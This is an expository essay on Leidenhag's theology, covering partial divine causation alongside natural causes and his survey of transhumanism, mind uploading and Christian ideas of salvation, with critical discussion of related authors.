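Leidenhag proposes that God and natural processes are each part of the cause. He borrows Kim's example of a car accident explained by an icy road and faulty brakes together. If God helped to produce the flagellum in this way, mutation and selection alone would not have produced it. Leidenhag and Behe would then agree that something more than natural causes was at work, but disagree about whether a biologist could discover this, because Leidenhag thinks that science can neither verify nor falsify God's guidance. He accuses both supporters of intelligent design and naturalistic theologians of making theology depend on scientific approval.

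The accident is an awkward comparison, however, because an investigator can find the ice and test the brakes. If natural causes were not enough to produce the flagellum, one would expect a biologist to notice that something was missing. A possible answer comes from the theologian Robert John Russell, who thinks God acts through quantum events without violating any law. God might then decide which of several possible mutations occurs, and a biologist would record an ordinary mutation. Leidenhag describes Russell's view in the 2019 article but does not adopt it, and he proposes no mechanism of his own in his reply to Skogholt.

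In *Natural Divine Causation, Causal Exclusion, and Overdetermination*, Lim (2021) doubts that the proposal is new. Peacocke had already written that higher and lower levels jointly determine what happens, and he modelled God's action on this relation. Lim also quotes Clayton as saying that emergentists must reject Kim's principle of closure, the claim that every physical event with a cause has a physical cause. If Lim is right, Leidenhag has criticised a view that neither Peacocke nor Clayton holds.

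The quotation from Clayton is less damaging to Leidenhag's argument than it seems. Clayton rejects the principle so that minds can affect bodies, but he can still believe that every natural event has a natural cause if he counts minds as natural causes. Leidenhag's argument depends only on that belief. Lim has a better case with Peacocke, although Peacocke also denied that God is an additional factor alongside natural processes.

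Lim also argues that one event can have two sufficient causes. In an example from the philosopher Sara Bernstein, two children throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant and set off an alarm. The alarm sounds exactly as it would have for one rock, but it seems wrong to deny that either child caused it. Even if Lim is right, this would not help Clayton, who believes that God's action changes the result, because a second sufficient cause, like the second rock, makes no difference to the result.

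Partial causation does not remove the problem of evil either. Skogholt argues that supporters of intelligent design are in a worse position than theistic evolutionists, because their God manages nature in detail. Leidenhag largely agrees, and adds that theologians who identify natural processes with God's actions make God a participant in the suffering in evolution. But Skogholt's argument also applies to partial causation. The bacterium that causes cholera swims with a flagellum, and if God helped to produce that flagellum, one can ask why. Leidenhag admits that God's permission of evil remains a mystery.

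### Purpose, joint explanations and mystery

Kauffman sees purpose even in a bacterium, which he regards as a very simple agent because it swims towards glucose to get food and can make a fatal mistake. In 2013 Leidenhag accepted that the language of purpose is hard to translate into physics but denied that this proves anything about what exists. He has since taken a greater interest in natural purpose. *About the Authors*, a journal's author note from his Edinburgh years, gives his research topic as the relation between purpose in nature and Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the world's final destiny.

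His article *Purpose for and within Creation: A Theological Appraisal of Organismic Teleology*, which RelBib lists among his newest titles, belongs to the same line of work. Organismic teleology is the purpose organisms themselves have, such as when a bacterium searches for food. A purpose *for* creation would be what God wants the world to become. A theologian who connects the two needs a further argument, because a bacterium can search for food even in a world that has no overall purpose.

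Leidenhag also co-edited the volume *Conjunctive Explanations in Science and Religion*. A conjunctive explanation joins two explanations that explain something better together than either does alone. For example, an antibiotic explains why a boy recovered, and his mother's decision to call a doctor explains why he received it. These explanations do not compete, because neither is complete. Partial causation has the same structure, with God's intention in place of the mother's decision. The difficulty is that we have independent evidence that mothers call doctors, but no comparable evidence that God's intention plays such a role.

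The model is in tension with Leidenhag's 2024 defence of apophaticism in science-engaged theology. An apophatic theologian would hesitate to list God among the causes of an event, the way an investigator lists ice and brakes among the causes of a crash. Leidenhag could answer that God makes a difference in a way nobody can describe, which would also explain why Leidenhag offers no mechanism. But in 2013 he argued that emergentists could not call a property mysterious and also claim to know that it has causal powers, and they could now raise the same objection to his claim about God.

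## Transhumanism and Christian ideas of salvation

Christians look to God for deliverance from death, while many transhumanists hope that engineers and doctors will provide it. Their hope raises the question of what will be left for God to do, which is much like the question Leidenhag asked about divine action. He surveyed the movement and the theological responses to it in *Saved through technology* (2020), published the year he moved to St Andrews.

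The article's subtitle contains the terms soteriology and eschatology. Soteriology is the doctrine of salvation, which covers what people need saving from, who saves them and how. Eschatology is the doctrine of what theologians call the last things, which include death, judgement, resurrection and the world's final destiny. The Christian belief that Jesus reconciles sinners with God is soteriological, and the belief that the dead will rise is eschatological.

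### What transhumanists hope for

Leidenhag writes in his abstract that transhumanists consider human beings to be at an early stage of their development and want to use science to radically enhance people's physical, intellectual, psychological and moral capacities. In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung (2023) use a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that puts more emphasis on ending ageing and does not mention moral capacities.

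Enhancement differs from therapy, at least in clear cases. A cochlear implant that allows a deaf child to hear is therapy, while a device that allowed her to hear bats' ultrasonic calls would be an enhancement. A drug that gave an 80-year-old man the memory he had at 40 would be harder to classify.

Older humanists also wanted people to improve, but they relied on education, art and friendship, and they thought a human life could be good as it was. Burdett and Leung contrast them with transhumanists, who want to alter the body directly and eventually to leave the human condition behind. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was thinking of humanity as a whole rising above itself. Bostrom traces the underlying wish back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh* and the alchemists' search for eternal youth.

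The singularity is a future point at which technology would advance so fast that human life would change beyond recognition. Many who expect it think it will come through machines that surpass human intelligence and design still better machines. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge compared the change to the rise of human life on earth.

Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its neurons connect, build a computer model that works the same way, and run it. Supporters believe that the running model would be the same person. Some imagine a gradual version, in which doctors replace the neurons a few at a time with synthetic parts and the patient never notices the change. Many transhumanists, but not all, accept mind uploading.

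### Leidenhag's survey

According to his abstract, Leidenhag outlines transhumanism's history and current debates, then discusses several theological responses. He argues that how people understand salvation affects whether they see conflict or a "cautious friendship" between Christianity and transhumanism. He ends by arguing that transhumanism itself gives rise to beliefs about salvation and the last things, which concern both human nature and the wider cosmos.

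Many transhumanists would dispute this last claim. Max More, one of the movement's leading philosophers, describes transhumanism as a nonreligious philosophy of life that rejects faith, worship and the supernatural. But a belief about salvation need not involve God. David Pearce, who co-founded the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, quotes the Buddha's wish that all living things be delivered from suffering, and comments that only advanced technology can achieve it. Pearce therefore has a view of what people need saving from and what will save them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also has an eschatology, since he regards evolution as a spiritual process that makes us more godlike and expects intelligent machines to spread through the universe.

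Leidenhag's claim is less convincing when applied to people with more modest hopes. A surgeon who wants a drug to keep her alert through a night shift wants to enhance a human capacity, but she need not have any view about the destiny of the cosmos. If every wish to be better off counted as a soteriology, the term would cover even routine dental care.

Leidenhag was stricter with religious naturalists, because he thought their awe at nature did not make their position religious. The two judgements are compatible if a movement can have beliefs about salvation without being a religion, which seems true in Pearce's case.

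Although the singularity is one of the article's keywords, Leidenhag does not appear to have published anything on AI risk or governance, and neither his RelBib record nor his University of St Andrews biography mentions either subject. Herzfeld discusses AI alongside genetic engineering, nanotechnology and energy in *Theology and Technology*, an entry in the encyclopaedia Leidenhag helps to edit. She argues that technology raises questions about human identity and our hopes for the future because its purpose is to transform our surroundings or ourselves.

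### Mind uploading and two meanings of salvation

Mind uploading, another of Leidenhag's keywords, is a good test of his claim that it matters what salvation means. To take an example that is not his, suppose technicians scan the brain of a dying Christian woman, and after her funeral a computer program starts running with her memories, sense of humour and faith.

Conflict looks unavoidable if salvation means rescue from death and the technicians did for her what she expected God to do. But it is doubtful that they rescued her. If the scan had left her brain unharmed, the program could have become conscious while she was still in her hospital bed, facing death exactly as before. The program would then be a copy of her, and its survival would be little comfort to her.

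Even if the program really is the woman, she can still die, since the computer could burn or the company could stop paying for electricity. Living as a program could postpone her death for a long time, but like a heart transplant, it does not compete with the Christian hope of resurrection, a new life that God gives after death.

If salvation means reconciliation with God, which Christians regard as a gift, uploading seems irrelevant to it. Suppose the woman had never made peace with her brother. Uploading would copy her memory of the quarrel without helping to end it, and there is no reason to think the scan would change her relationship with God either. A Christian could then support uploading as a kind of medicine while being cautious about practical matters, such as who can afford it and who controls the computer, which is roughly what one would expect of a cautious friendship.

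The meaning of salvation therefore matters, but so does the woman's reason for wanting the upload. She could accept it in the same spirit as a transplant if she wanted more years with her grandchildren. But wanting never to need God would conflict with Christianity, even if salvation means reconciliation. This is compatible with Leidenhag's claim, which is only that the understanding of salvation *affects* the relationship between transhumanism and Christianity.

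### Is a person information?

Burdett and Leung question an assumption that supporters of uploading need, namely that the woman is essentially information. They reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

1. The material of a person's brain makes little difference to who she is.
2. What makes her the same person over time must therefore be the information in her brain.
3. A computer that carries the same information carries the same person.

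They compare this view to two movements that the early church rejected. Gnostics believed that a divine spark was trapped in the body and had to escape, and docetists believed that Christ only seemed to have a body. Burdett and Leung add that transhumanists treat the "infosphere", the realm of information, as a final home without decay, much as believers treat heaven. Most transhumanists, however, say they do not believe in anything supernatural.

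The comparison with Gnosticism is only partly fair. A Gnostic soul leaves matter behind, but an uploaded mind needs a computer and a power supply, so the woman would still depend on matter. Burdett and Leung are right, however, that supporters of uploading treat her body as replaceable, which gives Christians who expect God to raise the body a reason to object.

Some of their evidence is also weak. They find religious themes in transhumanist art, and one of their two main examples is a version of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand in place of the human one. The picture comes from the cover of a book on transhumanism and Christian hope edited by the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, so it shows little about what transhumanists believe.

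Burdett and Leung think the assumption about information is present even in milder forms of transhumanism. They discuss a thought experiment in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, an Alzheimer's patient who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook functions as memory and is part of Otto's mind. Burdett and Leung see this as a step towards the idea that a device can become part of who someone is. But the notebook supplements Otto's brain, and he keeps his body. A person could accept Clark and Chalmers's argument and still think that an upload would be someone else.

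As an alternative, Burdett and Leung turn to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also says that we are our information but thinks that everything that exists consists of information and has some value because of it. They connect this with Thomas Aquinas's teaching that the soul is the form of the body, meaning that it makes this flesh a living human being. On such a view, information belongs in the physical world and does not have to be freed from it. Floridi considers transhumanism fanciful, but Burdett and Leung concede that his description of a person as a packet of information could support uploading.

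### Salvation achieved or received

Burdett and Leung point out that Aquinas would not have called the infosphere supernatural. He used that word for what creatures cannot reach without God's grace. If engineers can build an infosphere to hold uploaded minds, it is natural in his sense.

Many theologians go further and argue that nobody can achieve salvation by their own efforts. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower up to heaven and end up unable to understand one another. These theologians think such efforts fail because salvation is a share in God's love, which cannot be manufactured or taken by force, and not because God is guarding a privilege.

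Christians have long called this share in God's life deification. Transhumanists also write of becoming godlike, but they usually mean longer life, greater intelligence and sharper senses. Having these does not make someone good, as the myths of Zeus's adultery show. Cole-Turner nevertheless says that transhumanism came from Christianity. The word has a Christian precursor in *trasumanar*, a verb Dante coined in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human on the way to God.

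Leidenhag includes moral enhancement among the transhumanists' aims, and the contrast between power and love is too simple if it leaves this out. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that cleverer people will find new ways to do harm, and they want research into biomedical ways of improving people's character. Such a drug might calm the woman's brother enough for him to apologise, but she would still have to forgive him herself. A Christian could therefore hold that technology may make people readier to receive grace but cannot produce it.

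Christian hope also includes people whom no future technology could save. A child who died of plague in 1349 left no brain to scan, but those who believe in a general resurrection expect God to raise her. The Christian hope therefore includes more people, though this doesn't show that it is true. A transhumanist can reply that saving some people is better than saving none.

The Catholic International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) addresses the challenge of transhumanism as part of a broader study of human nature and technology. Mares (2026) reports its warning that people who put total trust in technology risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God". This warning applies better to a woman who uploads her mind so as never to need God than to one who wants more time with her family.

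### Moderate transhumanism

The Catholic theologian Benedikt Paul Göcke thinks Christians can support a moderate transhumanism. He imagines Christian cyborgs, people with partly artificial bodies who never die a natural death. He argues that their existence would not affect the Christian hope of immortality in God's presence, which he thinks technology can neither provide nor take away.

In *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, Mørch (2026) objects that transhumanism is never neutral in this way. Like Leidenhag, he finds beliefs about salvation and the last things within transhumanism itself, but he concludes that they conflict with Christian faith. This is plausible for Kurzweil, whose hopes extend to the whole universe, but less so for a Christian who only wants an artificial heart that lasts two hundred years. Mørch could reply that such a person uses a machine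 and is not a transhumanist, but then his disagreement with Göcke would be partly about what the word "transhumanist" means.

Mørch also accuses Göcke of dualism, because Göcke separates the created world from the world to come. The objection has some force, since Christians traditionally expect God to renew this world and raise the bodies people have now. If they are right, what people do to their bodies now might matter later. Göcke could answer that Christians already expect God to raise people who died with pacemakers and artificial hips, and it is hard to see why having more artificial parts would make a difference.

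It is harder to explain how someone who never dies could rise from the dead. But Göcke's cyborgs escape only natural death and could still die in an accident, such as a fall from a cliff. Paul also told the Corinthians that some believers would be alive at the end and that God would transform them without their dying first. A cyborg who lived until then would be in the same position as those believers.
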